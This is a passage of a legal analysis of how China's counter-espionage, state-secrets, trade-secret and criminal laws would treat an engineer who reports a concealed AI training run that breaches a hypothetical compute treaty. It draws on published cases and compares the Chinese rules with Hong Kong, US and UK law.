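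Article 16 carries no penalty of its own, so a colleague who noticed something and kept quiet would probably not be punished. But once officers start asking questions, the Article 60 penalty for withholding evidence applies to anyone who knows of the crime. The 2017 rules also cover people whom the state security organs have expressly told about the crime, so officers could tell a colleague about it, and that person could then be punished for refusing to give evidence.

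Helping the engineer is riskier than staying silent. Article 54 applies the penalties for espionage to anyone who knowingly gives a spy information, technology, premises or other support. A colleague who knew about the plan and lent the engineer a laptop could receive the same penalty.

Employers have legal reasons to watch their staff. Both the revised law and the MSS rules of 2021 require employers to teach employees about national security and mobilise them to prevent and stop espionage. Under Article 56 of the law, the state security organs can order a negligent employer to improve, can summon its managers for a talk and can issue a warning. If the failure is serious, the managers responsible may face disciplinary action.

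The 2014 law promised rewards for major contributions to counter-espionage work, and Article 9 of the revision extends them to people who report spying. The MSS had already issued rules in June 2022 on rewarding citizens who report acts that endanger national security. CISTEC's *中国の改正「反スパイ法」に関する補足（その2）* (2023) includes a Japanese translation of those rules and describes how the ministry used a new official site to ask the public for tips. Payments range from less than 10,000 yuan to more than 100,000 yuan, depending on how useful the report is.

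These rewards favour people who report a whistleblower over people who report a treaty breach. A colleague who reported the engineer for talking to a journalist could apply for a reward, but the engineer probably could not claim one for reporting the breach, because a company that exceeds a computing limit has not spied for anyone. An official might accept that a breach the company concealed endangered national security, but the Counter-Espionage Law does not require that view.

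### Penalties without a trial

The 2014 law did not provide for detention or fines for espionage that fell short of a crime. Article 54 now allows the state security organs to warn people or detain them for up to 15 days, and to fine them up to 50,000 yuan in addition or instead. More serious cases go to the criminal courts and can end in prison. Article 33 also allows exit bans.

Once a person's illegal gains reach 50,000 yuan, the fine rises to between one and five times the gains. If a treaty body paid the engineer a reward of 200,000 yuan and officials treated it as illegal gain, the fine could be from 200,000 to 1 million yuan. They could also confiscate the reward under Article 63. A treaty that offered large payments to informants in China would therefore also increase the fines they might face.

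Foreign recipients are at risk if they are in China. Under Article 66, the MSS can order foreigners who break the law out of the country, or deport them and ban them from returning for 10 years. The ministry's decision is final. A foreign journalist or inspector might lose access to China after one meeting with the engineer.

### Can the safeguards protect the engineer?

Before imposing an administrative penalty, the state security organs must explain the facts and legal basis and let the person respond. Article 67 also mentions a right to request a hearing. After the penalty, the person has 60 days under Article 68 to ask for administrative review and, if that fails, 15 days to sue. A lawsuit could correct a clear mistake, such as a penalty for a report that never reached a foreigner. It offers less protection against a broad reading of "national security and interests", since a Chinese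 court would have to overrule the security authorities on a security question. The engineer might also finish a 15-day detention before a judge looks at the case.

Article 52 lets anyone complain about state security officers who abuse their powers or break the law. The complaint can go to a higher state security organ, a supervisory organ or the prosecutors, and whichever body receives it must investigate and report the result. The article also forbids retaliation. A complaint might help if officers held the engineer for longer than 24 hours on a summons. But the article doesn't cover complaints about the AI company, and it is of little use against officers who stayed within their broad powers.

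A confession may be more effective than either of these. Under Article 55, people who turn themselves in or help the authorities may receive a lighter penalty or none. Global Times' *Defense industry employee spared from prosecution after voluntarily reporting foreign spy recruitment* (2026) describes how Zhang, a researcher who had done paid consulting while at a university abroad, avoided prosecution this way. Zhang gave two consultants internal information from an earlier research project. After returning to China and joining a defence institute, Zhang became suspicious, broke off contact and told the institute during a routine interview. The institute alerted the state security authorities, who found that the consultants worked for a foreign intelligence service.

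The MSS decided not to take legal action, saying that Zhang had come forward voluntarily, had not known who the consultants were, had cut off contact, and had caused no serious harm. The ministry publicised the case itself and may have chosen it to encourage others to confess. An engineer who had knowingly sent logs to a newspaper could meet only some of these conditions, and perhaps fewer if the story had already embarrassed the government.

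The 2017 rules also count exposing other offenders and supplying important leads as helpful conduct that can reduce a penalty. An engineer who had contacted a journalist or treaty inspector might therefore avoid detention by identifying that person's other sources.

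## The 2024 State Secrets Law revision: which AI information is protected

The engineer could break the State Secrets Law without contacting a foreigner, because only people authorized to know a state secret may have access to it. The legislature passed the law in 1988 and revised it in 2010 and again on 27 February 2024, effective 1 May. A translation that JETRO updated in March 2026 lists no later revision.

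Two sets of detailed rules followed. The State Council's implementing regulations took effect on 1 September 2024. The national secrecy administration, which supervises secrecy work across China, then issued classification rules that took effect on 1 May 2025.

### How information becomes a state secret

Under Article 2 of the National People's Congress text, a state secret is information that bears on national security and interests, that officials have classified by legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a set time. On paper, sensitive information becomes a state secret only when someone with authority classifies it.

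Article 13 lists the subjects that state secrets can cover: major state decisions, defence, foreign affairs, economic and social development, science and technology, national security work and criminal investigations. The secrecy administration can add others. Few subjects that matter to a government fall outside this list. A large training run could come under science and technology, and a decision to break a treaty could come under foreign affairs. Information on these subjects can be a state secret only if leaking it could harm China's security or interests.

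The *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2024) sets three levels of secrecy, which are top secret, secret and confidential in its English translation.

| Level | Expected harm from a leak | Usual maximum term | Government offices that can classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret | Extremely serious | 30 years | Central and provincial |
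| Secret | Serious | 20 years | Central, provincial and city |
| Confidential | Some harm | 10 years | Central, provincial and city |

Officials decide what to classify using lists of secret matters in each field. The secrecy administration writes these lists, often with the relevant ministry, and the Central Military Commission writes those for the armed forces. The 2024 revision requires the lists to be necessary and reasonable. Legislators added those words after some colleagues warned against excessive classification, according to the committee reports that Geotechnopolit translated in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* But officials only have to publish a list "within a relevant range", and the 2025 classification rules allow the list itself to be secret.

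To classify a document, the employee handling it proposes a secrecy level, how long it stays secret and who may know its contents. A designated classification officer approves the proposal and keeps a written record. The organisation must then mark the document or, if it cannot, notify those people in writing.

Companies can sometimes classify information too. Government offices may delegate the power to an organisation that does classified work for them, or to one that regularly produces secrets on the lists (an average of at least six a year over three years). The delegation must be in writing and normally lasts no more than five years. A private AI company could use this power to classify work on a government contract, but not to hide an unrelated commercial model.

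An organisation needs no such power for derived classification, which extends an existing secret to new documents. Under the State Council's implementing regulations, this applies when a document repeats existing secrets, contains their key points, or summarises, combines or adds detail to them. The original classifier can also require it. If a ministry's secret plan called for a company to do a training run on 50,000 chips, the logs would add detail to the plan, so the company would have to classify them. The 2025 rules exclude documents that arise from classified work but don't reveal its content, such as a bill for the project team's lunch.

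Ordinary data can also become secret when someone combines them. If the combined data reach "a certain precision or scale" and meet the legal tests, but are not on any list, the organisation must protect them and ask the responsible ministry for a decision. One site's electricity bill is unlikely to qualify, but a table of the chips, power use and running time of every large cluster might, because it would show how much computing power China has.

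Organisations must now review their secrets every year, rather than periodically as the 2010 law required. They must declassify a matter if it is no longer on the lists or if they could publish it without harm. However, the organisation that classified a matter also reviews it, and employees have no right to request a review.

### When a company's AI work would qualify

A private company's model can be a state secret only if the work is connected to a classified matter, most obviously through a state or military contract; being advanced is not enough. Companies that develop weapons or build classified information systems need a secrecy licence. An organisation doing classified work must normally use only Chinese citizens for it, and must have had no leaks in the past year. The government client has to set the contract's secrecy level and sign confidentiality agreements with the organisations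 and individuals involved. An engineer on such a contract should therefore know that the work is classified, even if a particular log is unmarked.

Training a model on classified records is harder to assess. Logs that quoted the records would be secret, but the rules do not address whether a finished model "summarises" its training data. The law forbids storing or processing state secrets on unclassified systems, so if the engineer found the logs on the company's ordinary network, that would be some evidence that the run involved no classified data, although the company might have broken the rules.

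The government's 2015 rules on scientific secrets cover research plans, projects and results only if officials have classified them, so public money alone does not make a computing project secret. A ministry might classify a computing project for the security services, but a city that subsidised a data centre for start-ups would want customers to know about it.

Most other information about a company's AI work would be a commercial secret. The 2025 rules forbid officials to classify commercial secrets as state secrets. The market regulator's trade-secret rules, in force since 1 June 2026, protect data, algorithms and code that are not public, have commercial value and are reasonably protected by the company. *China adds data, AI to trade secret rules to block leaks* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) reports that state television described this as the first time Chinese law had protected such digital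 assets as trade secrets. Shanghai's market regulator had already published a trade-secret guide for AI companies in November 2024, so officials there evidently expect much of the industry's work to count as commercial secrets.

The boundary is less firm than it sounds. The trade-secret rules also place commercial information that is a state secret under the State Secrets Law, so their drafters must have expected some overlap. The ban in the 2025 rules probably stops officials from classifying information just to protect a company's profits, but it may not stop them from classifying a valuable technology that appears on a secrecy list.

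This matters to the engineer because lawfully disclosing a trade secret to a state organ, or to a statutory body with administrative functions, is generally not an infringement if the purpose is to expose illegal acts or protect national security or the public interest. If the company concealed a breach, the engineer could rely on this exception when taking the logs to a Chinese regulator.

The exception does not mention newspapers and probably does not cover a foreign treaty body. Without it, the fine for infringement is 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million in serious cases, including those that harm national interests. Anyone who induces an infringement by offering a reward also infringes, so a treaty body that paid for trade secrets could be liable. The engineer would lose the exception if the logs turned out to be a state secret.

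### Work secrets

Article 64 of the revised law also protects work secrets. These are not state secrets, but matters that an organisation produces or obtains while performing its functions and that would have "certain adverse effects" if disclosed. An October 2023 draft referred to harm to the organisation's work, national security or the public interest, but the final text leaves the adverse effects undefined.

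NBC Chicago reported that Jeremy Daum called this article "the most problematic" part of the revision and warned that departments might apply the work-secret label too eagerly. Geotechnopolit, who writes the Geopolitechs newsletter, replies that work secrets mainly concern government staff. Civil servants have had a duty to keep them since the Civil Servant Law of 2005, and the United States has a similar category called controlled unclassified information. Geotechnopolit argues that legislators kept the wording general so that later rules could supply the detail, but accepts that the result is ambiguous.

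The 2024 regulations largely support Geotechnopolit's view. They require central government bodies to define the work secrets in their own fields, and the penalty for a serious leak is disciplinary action rather than a fine or prison. Dang's *China rolls out strict new measures for government sector* also describes the regulations as tightening controls on officials. But Daum's concern remains, because the ministries that might overuse the "work secret" label also decide what it covers. Under Article 64, work secrets were to have separate rules, but no national set appears to be public.

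Companies may not be entirely exempt from the work-secret rules, because the law uses "organisations" (*danwei*) to include any that handle state secrets. A company with a classified government contract might therefore have work secrets of its own. But a private training run is not a public function, so the engineer's logs would probably not qualify, though correspondence with a regulator about the run might.

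The rules on work secrets could instead obstruct the report after the engineer has made it. A regulator that collected the logs would have "obtained" them while performing its functions, so it could label them a work secret and forbid its staff to share them with a treaty body.

### Duties of secret-related personnel

The law classes people whose posts give them access to state secrets as secret-related personnel. It divides them into core, important and general personnel according to how much secret material they handle. The employer must vet candidates before they start work. Former employers, schools and local offices must cooperate, and the police or state security organs can help if asked. Candidates who pass must also complete training and sign a confidentiality undertaking before they start.

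While they hold the post, the employer regularly checks that they are keeping their undertakings and periodically repeats the vetting. They need approval to go abroad. Officials must refuse it if they think the trip would endanger national security or seriously harm national interests. Travellers must also report on their time abroad.

Before leaving the job, they attend a security interview, sign another undertaking, and return any secret documents and devices. A declassification period follows, in which they may not take jobs or go abroad in breach of the rules. This forbids only some foreign travel, although Geotechnopolit describes it as a ban on foreign travel until the period ends. The employer sets the length of the period, and the duty to keep the secrets continues after it. If someone quits without permission, the employer must report it to the secrecy department. The regulations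 provide for compensation to people whose rights are harmed by these restrictions.

An engineer on a purely commercial project should not be in this category, although officials can restrict the travel of private AI staff in other ways. Someone who moved from a classified project to a commercial one could still be in a declassification period. If that person reported the commercial run, investigators could ask whether any of the evidence came from the earlier job.

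### Sending or posting a state secret

All citizens must protect state secrets, not just those in special posts. Nobody may hold secret documents illegally, send them by ordinary courier, take them abroad without approval, or discuss their content in private messages. A citizen who discovers a leak must try to contain it and report it promptly.

Under the secrecy administration's rules on leak cases, which took effect in 2018, a leak occurs when anyone who should not know a secret learns it, even if that person is not hostile. Sending a secret over the internet without officially compliant protection also counts as a leak, even if nobody reads the message. An engineer could therefore commit a leak by emailing logs containing state secrets to a Chinese regulator, and sending them through an ordinary encrypted app would probably still be a leak.

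Posting the logs on social media would also create legal duties for internet companies. Article 34 requires network operators to manage what their users publish. When they find a suspected leak, they must immediately stop transmitting it, keep records and inform the secrecy department, the police or the state security organs. The 2010 law applied to posts that involved a leak. The legislature added the word "suspected", which gives companies less time to check whether a post is a leak.

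Under the 2024 regulations, operators must also have a system for handling complaints and an emergency plan for leaks. In serious cases, operators that fail to contain a leak or refuse to cooperate with an investigation face fines of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. Responsible managers can be fined up to 100,000 yuan. Neither the law nor the regulations penalises a company for removing a lawful post by mistake, so a cautious moderator would probably delete a post about 50,000 hidden chips. The company would keep the records that could identify the engineer.

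### No exception for exposing wrongdoing

Neither the State Secrets Law nor its implementing regulations contain an exception for people who reveal state secrets to expose illegality or warn the public of danger.

The regulations also forbid officials to classify information that other laws require them to publish. Officials who classify something improperly can face discipline if the consequences are serious. But no rule specifically forbids classification that would hide a violation of the law.

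The regulations protect people who report suspected breaches of secrecy law. This might help in the unusual case where a company had classified an illegal run without authority, because the engineer could report the improper classification to the secrecy department. The department could correct the classification but would have no duty to act on the treaty breach. If the classification was proper, the engineer would have no breach of secrecy law to report.

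### Hong Kong's "specified disclosure" defence

Hong Kong has such an exception. Its Safeguarding National Security Ordinance, which took effect on 23 March 2024, uses categories of state secret close to the mainland's, including science and technology. But a person accused of unlawfully disclosing a state secret can argue that it was a "specified disclosure". This has three conditions:

- The purpose is to reveal a serious threat to public order, safety or health, or something that seriously affects the government's ability to perform its functions.
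- The disclosure goes no further than necessary.
- The public interest in disclosure manifestly outweighs the public interest in secrecy.

A court also considers whether the person had reasonable alternatives and tried them first.

If the engineer worked in Hong Kong and the logs contained a state secret, the engineer would have to show that the run seriously threatened public safety, because revealing a treaty breach is not itself a permitted purpose. Evidence that the model could help people make biological weapons would be more useful than the chip count. If the company concealed the breach, the engineer could also argue that the deception seriously affected the government's ability to regulate AI. Publishing the complete logs would be hard to justify if the chip count and running time were enough.

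The word "manifestly" makes the defence hard to establish, and the defence does not cover the ordinance's separate espionage offence. The courts also have limited control over what counts as secret, because the 2020 National Security Law binds them to the Chief Executive's certificate on that question. Even so, the defence shows that a broad Chinese definition of state secrets can coexist with a public-interest exception. It would not help an engineer on the mainland, but treaty negotiators could cite it as a precedent within China.

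### Secrecy laws in other countries

Chinese officials could fairly reply that every state punishes people who leak classified material. They also have a practical reason for strict rules. Justice and secrecy officials said in China Daily's *New regulations to help protect State secrets* (2024) that digitising state secrets had made leaks and theft more varied and harder to detect.

Like Chinese law, American and British secrecy laws lack a public-interest defence. The American Espionage Act of 1917 has none, and in 2002 Britain's House of Lords held that David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, could not rely on one under the Official Secrets Act 1989. An American or British engineer who gave classified logs to a foreign inspector could also go to prison. A treaty that relied on such reports would need exemptions in all three countries' laws.

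The Chinese definition is broader than the American one, but the two overlap. A 2009 American executive order also allows officials to classify scientific, technological and economic information related to national security. It generally covers only information that the government owns, controls or has commissioned, and it forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law. However, the US Atomic Energy Act restricts certain nuclear weapons information even when private parties produce it, and American officials can impose secrecy orders on private patent applications. The Chinese law has no general requirement that the government own or control the information, and officials do not have to publish the secrecy lists.

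The two countries differ more clearly on independent review. An American with authorised access to classified information can challenge its classification and appeal to an interagency panel. In an Espionage Act trial, a jury must decide whether the information relates to national defence. These safeguards are limited, because the panel is part of the executive branch and American judges rarely overrule a classification decision. In China, only organisations can use the objection procedure in the 2024 regulations, and they must raise an objection with the original classifier before turning to a secrecy department. Until the objection is decided, they must protect the material at the highest level proposed.

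In the United States, a 1998 law lets intelligence employees and contractors take an urgent concern to an inspector general and then to the intelligence committees in Congress. Critics point out that its protection against retaliation was weak, and the channel doesn't help someone who wants to alert another country. Still, it allows classified evidence to reach people outside the agency at fault. The Chinese secrecy law and regulations create no comparable channel to an elected body or any other independent office.

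Chinese and American law are more alike on commercial secrets. A 2016 American law gives immunity to people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. Neither this immunity nor the Chinese trade-secret exception covers disclosure to a newspaper.

### Are the engineer's logs a state secret?

If a company conceals a breach, the logs of the run are probably not state secrets. Officials would not have classified a run they do not know about, and the company cannot classify its own commercial project, so the logs would be a commercial secret. A manager who called them a state secret would be bluffing or mistaken. An engineer could ask to see a marking or a written notice, but asking might reveal that someone was planning a report.

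However, the company might be using some of the 50,000 chips for a classified military contract. The same logs could then contain details of that work as well as evidence of the breach, and derived classification might apply. Removing the military details would reduce the risk, if the engineer could identify them.

A state-approved breach is more likely to involve a state secret, though approval alone does not classify anything. An official who only told the company to go ahead would not have followed the legal procedure for classification. A ministry that deliberately broke a treaty would have good reason to classify the decision, and the company might then have to classify logs that revealed it. Removing details from the evidence would help much less in this case, because a summary of a secret is also secret. The total of 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations alone might reveal the secret.

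The missing mark helps the engineer's case in both versions, but it does not settle whether the logs are secret. The company may have notified an authorised group in writing without telling the engineer, or staff may have forgotten to mark the file. The drafters of the 2025 rules clearly expected such mistakes, since the rules provide for discipline when officials fail to classify or mark a secret. In a leak case, a secrecy department can also rule on the logs' status afterwards.

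The engineer cannot easily get a ruling beforehand. The regulations let organisations, but not individuals, refer unclear matters to the secrecy authorities, which must decide within 10 working days. An engineer who asked informally would have to describe the logs to officials who investigate leaks. If the logs turned out to be secret, the question could become evidence that the engineer had suspected they were.

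## Criminal penalties for passing information abroad, and how courts have applied them

If officers treated the engineer's report as a crime, the sentence could range from a fine to death, depending mostly on who received the logs and what officials certified them to be.

### Five possible charges

Five offences in the Criminal Law could apply to an insider report.

| Offence | Recipient | What the person supplies or obtains | Prison term |
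|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage (Article 110) | A spy organisation or its agent | Nothing in particular; accepting a mission is enough | 10 years to life, or 3 to 10 years if relatively minor |
| Supplying secrets abroad (Article 111) | Any foreign organisation or person | State secrets or intelligence | 5 to 10 years; 10 years to life if especially serious; up to 5 years if relatively minor |
| Illegally obtaining secrets (Article 282) | None needed | State secrets | Up to 3 years, or 3 to 7 years if serious |
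| Leaking secrets (Article 398) | Anyone not authorised to know | State secrets | Up to 3 years if serious, or 3 to 7 years if especially serious |
| Supplying commercial secrets abroad (Article 219-1) | Any foreign organisation or person | Commercial secrets | Up to 5 years or only a fine; more than 5 years if serious |

The terms for the first two offences follow the legislature's English text in China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020). An amendment in force since March 2024 dealt mainly with bribery and corruption in companies and left all five articles unchanged.

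Article 110 applies to people who join a spy organisation or accept a mission from it or its agent, and so endanger national security. A person can be guilty without passing on any secret. The crime is narrower than the administrative definition of espionage, which also covers dealings with foreigners who are not spies.

An engineer who sent the logs to a foreign newspaper or treaty body would more naturally be charged under Article 111. Prosecutors would have to show that the engineer had illegally supplied a state secret or intelligence to a foreigner, but not that anyone had paid for it or that the recipient worked for a government. Under Article 113, courts can impose the death penalty for either crime if the harm is extremely serious or the circumstances are extremely grave.

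Articles 282 and 398 can apply even if the logs never leave China. Article 282 punishes people who steal, spy out or buy state secrets, which does not describe an engineer who received the logs at work. It also provides up to three years in prison for anyone who illegally holds material from the top two secrecy levels and refuses to explain its source and purpose. If the logs were classified that highly, an engineer who kept a copy at home and stayed silent under questioning could commit this crime without reporting anything. Article 398 is aimed at officials, but courts can also punish other people under it, and it covers careless leaks as well as deliberate ones.

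Article 219-1 is newer, dating from March 2021, and requires neither a state secret nor intelligence. Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *China’s National People’s Congress Releases Translation of Criminal Law Including IP Provisions* reproduces the legislature's wording, which sets no minimum profit or loss for the basic offence. The American law firm's *Heavier Criminal Penalties for Chinese Intellectual Property Infringement* describes the upper term as open-ended, although China's general limit of 15 years on a fixed term for a single crime should cap it. The firm also points out that the American crime of economic espionage requires a benefit to a foreign government or a body it controls, while Article 219-1 covers any foreign recipient. This difference is smaller in practice because American prosecutors can charge ordinary trade-secret theft, which carries up to 10 years in prison, when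 the beneficiary is a private company.

A Chinese citizen who left China before making the report could still face these charges. Article 7 of the Criminal Law covers crimes that Chinese citizens commit abroad, according to a translation kept by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body that monitors human rights there. The authorities may waive prosecution if the maximum sentence is three years or less, but the offences of supplying information to foreigners all have higher maximums.

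### The Supreme People's Court's 2001 interpretation

Article 111 does not define "intelligence" or an "especially serious" case. The Supreme People's Court defined both in an interpretation that took effect in January 2001. *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used*, published by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, has the Chinese text and a partial translation. The interpretation appears to still be in force, although it cites articles of the 1988 secrecy law that the legislature has since renumbered.

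It defines intelligence as matters that bear on national security and interests and that either are not yet public or should not be public under the relevant rules. Information that has already appeared in public can therefore still count as intelligence if a rule prohibited its disclosure. The number of chips in a hidden training run would easily qualify as not yet public.

The interpretation then ties the sentence to the secrecy level of the material and the harm done.

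| Usual sentence | Secrecy level | Or harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years to life, with death possible in the gravest cases | One top-secret item, or three secret items | Especially serious |
| 5 to 10 years | One secret item, or three confidential items | Serious |
| Up to 5 years | Fewer than three confidential items, or intelligence only | Less than serious |

If the engineer's logs were only intelligence, the sentence would normally be no more than five years, unless prosecutors could show serious harm. If officials certified the same logs as top secret, the sentence would normally be at least 10 years.

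Under Article 5 of the interpretation, a person who supplies an unmarked item to a foreigner is guilty of supplying a state secret if they knew, or should have known, that it bore on national security and interests. Read literally, this could make any sensitive document a state secret. It may instead cover only real secrets that somebody failed to mark. That reading fits better with Article 1, which keeps a separate offence for intelligence that is not a state secret. The narrower reading could reduce the engineer's sentence but would not prevent a conviction, because the logs could still be intelligence.

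On either reading, prosecutors would need to prove only that the engineer should have seen the logs' importance to national security, not that the engineer knew they were secret. An anonymous engineer who sent raw files without comment might dispute that. A journalist or inspector would need an explanation of why 30,000 undeclared chips mattered to other governments, but an engineer who gave one in a covering letter could hardly deny seeing the logs' importance.

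Under Article 6, someone who sends state secrets or intelligence to a foreigner over the internet commits the Article 111 offence, which carries a maximum of life imprisonment or death. Posting state secrets online is instead an offence under Article 398 if the circumstances are serious, with a maximum of seven years in prison. The rule on posting does not mention intelligence, so an engineer who posted unclassified logs on a Chinese website might commit neither offence, even though foreigners could read the post within minutes.

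The engineer could not rely on this gap. Prosecutors might argue that the post supplied information to foreigners, especially if it appeared on a foreign platform. The company could also accuse the engineer of ordinary trade-secret infringement, which is a crime under Article 219 when the circumstances are serious and carries up to 10 years in prison.

### After-the-fact classification

Under Article 7 of the interpretation, as under the Counter-Espionage Law, the secrecy departments decide whether material was secret. They may confirm that it was already classified when it was disclosed, or they may rely on a classification that officials made only afterward. The prosecutions of Shi Tao and Xue Feng illustrate the difference.

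Shi, the journalist whose emails the Beijing State Security Bureau obtained from Yahoo, worked for a business newspaper in Changsha. On 20 April 2004, Shi emailed notes of an official instruction to the editor of Democracy Forum, a New York website banned in China. The instruction concerned exiled dissidents who might return for the 15th anniversary of the Tiananmen crackdown, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Court upholds 10-year sentence for journalist Shi Tao*. In a verdict published by Global Voices, the court found that Shi used an alias and asked the editor to spread the information quickly without naming Shi. The public accounts of the case mention no payment.

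The State Secrecy Bureau certified that the headings in Shi's notes were basically the same as those in a top-secret Party document. Newswatch's *Yahoo’s cooperation helped China jail journalist* (2005) reports that Shi admitted sending the email but disputed that the document was secret. The court convicted Shi under Article 111 and sentenced him to 10 years in prison, the usual minimum for top-secret material. Shi left prison in August 2013, according to Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *Shi Tao (师涛)*.

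Shi's case is better evidence that a court can treat notes on a secret as the secret itself than that officials can designate a secret after the fact. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Falling Short* (2008) cites it for the latter, and the certificate did come after the fact. By the court's account, however, the Party document was already top secret, and the bureau only matched Shi's notes to it.

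Xue Feng's case is the clearer example of information being classified after the event. Xue, a Chinese-born American geologist at the American energy consultancy IHS, helped the firm buy a commercial database in 2005. The database contained the locations and reserves of 32,115 oil wells and prospecting sites, most of them owned by state-controlled PetroChina. Officials classified the information only after the sale, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Beijing Court Sentences American Geologist to Eight Years for State Secrets* (2010). State security officers detained Xue in November 2007.

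The defence did not deny that Xue had obtained the data. Xue's lawyer, Tong Wei, argued that such information was publicly and commercially available in most countries, and sellers had advertised this database online for years. But Associated Press (2010) reported that the court relied on the national secrecy administration's finding that the material was classified as secret or confidential. In July 2010 the court sentenced Xue to eight years in prison and a fine of 200,000 yuan.

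A defence lawyer can reasonably object that a person cannot supply a state secret before the information has been declared secret. Tong told reporters that the Beijing High People's Court did not consider the timing when it rejected Xue's appeal in February 2011, but instead deferred to the government's power to declare information secret (Taipei Times, 2011). The Dui Hua Foundation's *Beijing Court Upholds Verdict Against American Geologist on State Secrets Charge* (2011) adds that IHS continued to operate in China and sell the same data. The foundation campaigns for prisoners in China. Joshua Rosenzweig, who worked for it, said people cannot always know before a transaction that it is wrong (China Economic Review, *US geologist gets 8 years under state secrets law*).

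Xue's conviction may be a weaker precedent today. The 2025 classification rules ban treating commercial secrets as state secrets, which would give the engineer's lawyer an argument that Tong did not have. The oil data also belonged largely to state companies, while the engineer works for a private one. But the court left the classification decision to the secrecy authorities, and the newer rules do not let a judge overrule them. Prosecutors also have less need to classify anything late, since they could call unpublished logs intelligence and still use Article 111.

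### When officials call the recipient a spy

Dong Yuyu was convicted of espionage under Article 110, so who Dong met mattered more than whether the information was secret. Dong was deputy head of commentary at Guangming Daily, a Party newspaper, and regularly met foreign diplomats and journalists. Officers detained Dong on 21 February 2022 during a meal with a Japanese diplomat in Beijing, and a court sentenced Dong to seven years in prison on 29 November 2024, according to the Nieman Foundation's *Chinese court upholds seven-year prison sentence for Chinese journalist Dong Yuyu*. That sentence falls in the range for "relatively minor" espionage.

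The judgment against Dong Yuyu named the Japanese embassy as an espionage organisation and the diplomats he had met as its agents, according to his family's *Statement on Dong Yuyu’s Verdict and Sentencing* (2024). The Ministry of State Security (MSS) had determined that eight diplomats Dong had met over two decades, including a former ambassador, were agents. The trial court accepted that determination without examining the reasons for it, the family said in a second statement, *Family Statement on Dong Yuyu’s Appeals Session at the Beijing High Court*, published by the National Press Club.

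Dong's family argued that he could not have known the diplomats were spies, since China had approved the ambassador's appointment and had never expelled any of the eight. Prosecutors replied that some of the diplomats' business cards carried characters that mean "intelligence" in Chinese. In Japanese, the same characters more often mean "information". On appeal, Dong's lawyers submitted a letter from the current Japanese ambassador disputing the MSS's finding.

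The defence also denied that Dong had gained anything. His family said his only rewards from the diplomats were a signed lunch menu and a photograph, although prosecutors also counted academic fellowships in the United States and Japan as benefits. The family thought the alleged secret was probably a news story that was already public. Daily Maverick's *Chinese court rejects appeal by journalist jailed on spy charges* (2025) reports that Beijing's High Court rejected the appeal in November 2025 and gave no reason. A foreign ministry spokesman said that Chinese courts act strictly in accordance with the law.

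The court did not publish its judgment, and nearly everything known about the evidence comes from Dong's family and lawyers, so the prosecution may have had a stronger case than they describe. If their account is right, the engineer would take a serious risk by meeting any foreign official, because the MSS can decide after the meeting that the official was a spy. An engineer who followed the official's instructions, for instance by collecting a second set of logs, would look much more like someone who had accepted a mission.

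### Selling secrets and disclosing them without payment

Chinese officials often publicise cases of people who sold secrets to foreign intelligence agencies. In March 2025 the MSS described a former assistant engineer at a research institute, surnamed Liu, who had copied a lot of classified material before resigning over a missed promotion. After losing money on shares, Liu sold some of the files cheaply to a foreign spy agency, then travelled through several countries trying to sell more. A court convicted Liu of espionage and illegally providing state secrets and sentenced Liu to death, according to Global Times' *Researcher sentenced to death for selling state secrets after resignation* (2025).

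Liu confessed during the investigation, but the MSS reported no legal defence. It also withheld Liu's full name and the name of the institute, as NDTV's *Chinese Engineer Sentenced To Death For Leaking Government Secrets* notes, so outsiders cannot check the account. In September 2025 the ministry publicised the case of a former official whom a foreign spy had blackmailed. The official received a death sentence with a two-year reprieve, according to Hands Off Cain's *FORMER OFFICIAL OF MINISTRY SENTENCED TO DEATH WITH TWO-YEAR REPRIEVE* (2025). Courts normally commute such a sentence to life imprisonment if the prisoner commits no further intentional crime.

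An unpaid engineer who gave a newspaper one set of unmarked logs as evidence of a treaty breach would be far less likely than Liu to face the death penalty. Liu took files known to be classified, chose a spy agency as the buyer and wanted money.

People who were apparently unpaid have also received long sentences. In 1999 Fan Baolin, a state security officer in Shaanxi, obtained six top-secret documents showing that Beijing refused to let exiled democracy activists return. Fan, who sympathised with the 1989 protests, sent them to the Federation for a Democratic China, a pro-democracy group founded in Paris. The Dui Hua Foundation reports that a court sentenced Fan to life in prison in February 2001 and that Fan served 17 years. Fan was exposing a hidden government policy, as an engineer would be if they reported a breach the state had approved.

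The secrecy level seems to explain these sentences better than the money does. Fan and Shi supplied top-secret material and received life and 10 years respectively. Xue received eight years for material at the two lower levels, even though the transaction was commercial. The 2001 interpretation would produce this pattern. For the engineer, refusing a reward would remove evidence of a selfish motive, but it would do little to counter a certificate that the material was top secret.

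### Chip and technology workers

The conviction closest to the engineer's situation involved no state secret. Zheng had been a thin-film equipment engineer at what a Shanghai court called a "storage company", probably a maker of memory chips. After leaving, Zheng became a paid expert for a consultancy and collected information from former colleagues. In a telephone interview in February 2022, Zheng passed it on to a client Zheng knew was foreign. Zheng's illegal profit was 2,062.40 yuan, about $300.

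The Shanghai branch of the state security organs detained Zheng that September. The court sentenced Zheng to two and a half years in prison and a fine of 10,000 yuan under Article 219-1, according to Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *Conviction Under China’s Version of the Economic Espionage Act*. Zheng confessed, confirmed that the company had never published the information, and did not appeal.

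The court relied on the company's confidentiality policy and the agreements Zheng had signed as proof that the information was a commercial secret. The engineer has signed a similar clause. The court also said that someone who is not told a client is foreign, but should know and does not care, counts as knowing. It treated organisations in Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as foreign too, so an engineer who chose a Hong Kong newspaper to avoid dealing with foreigners would get no protection under this article.

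Zheng's case differs importantly from an insider report because Zheng was helping the company's competitors, not exposing wrongdoing. The engineer could argue that a company has no legitimate commercial interest in hiding an illegal training run. That argument would be strongest for the chip count and running time, and weakest for details of the software that competitors could copy.

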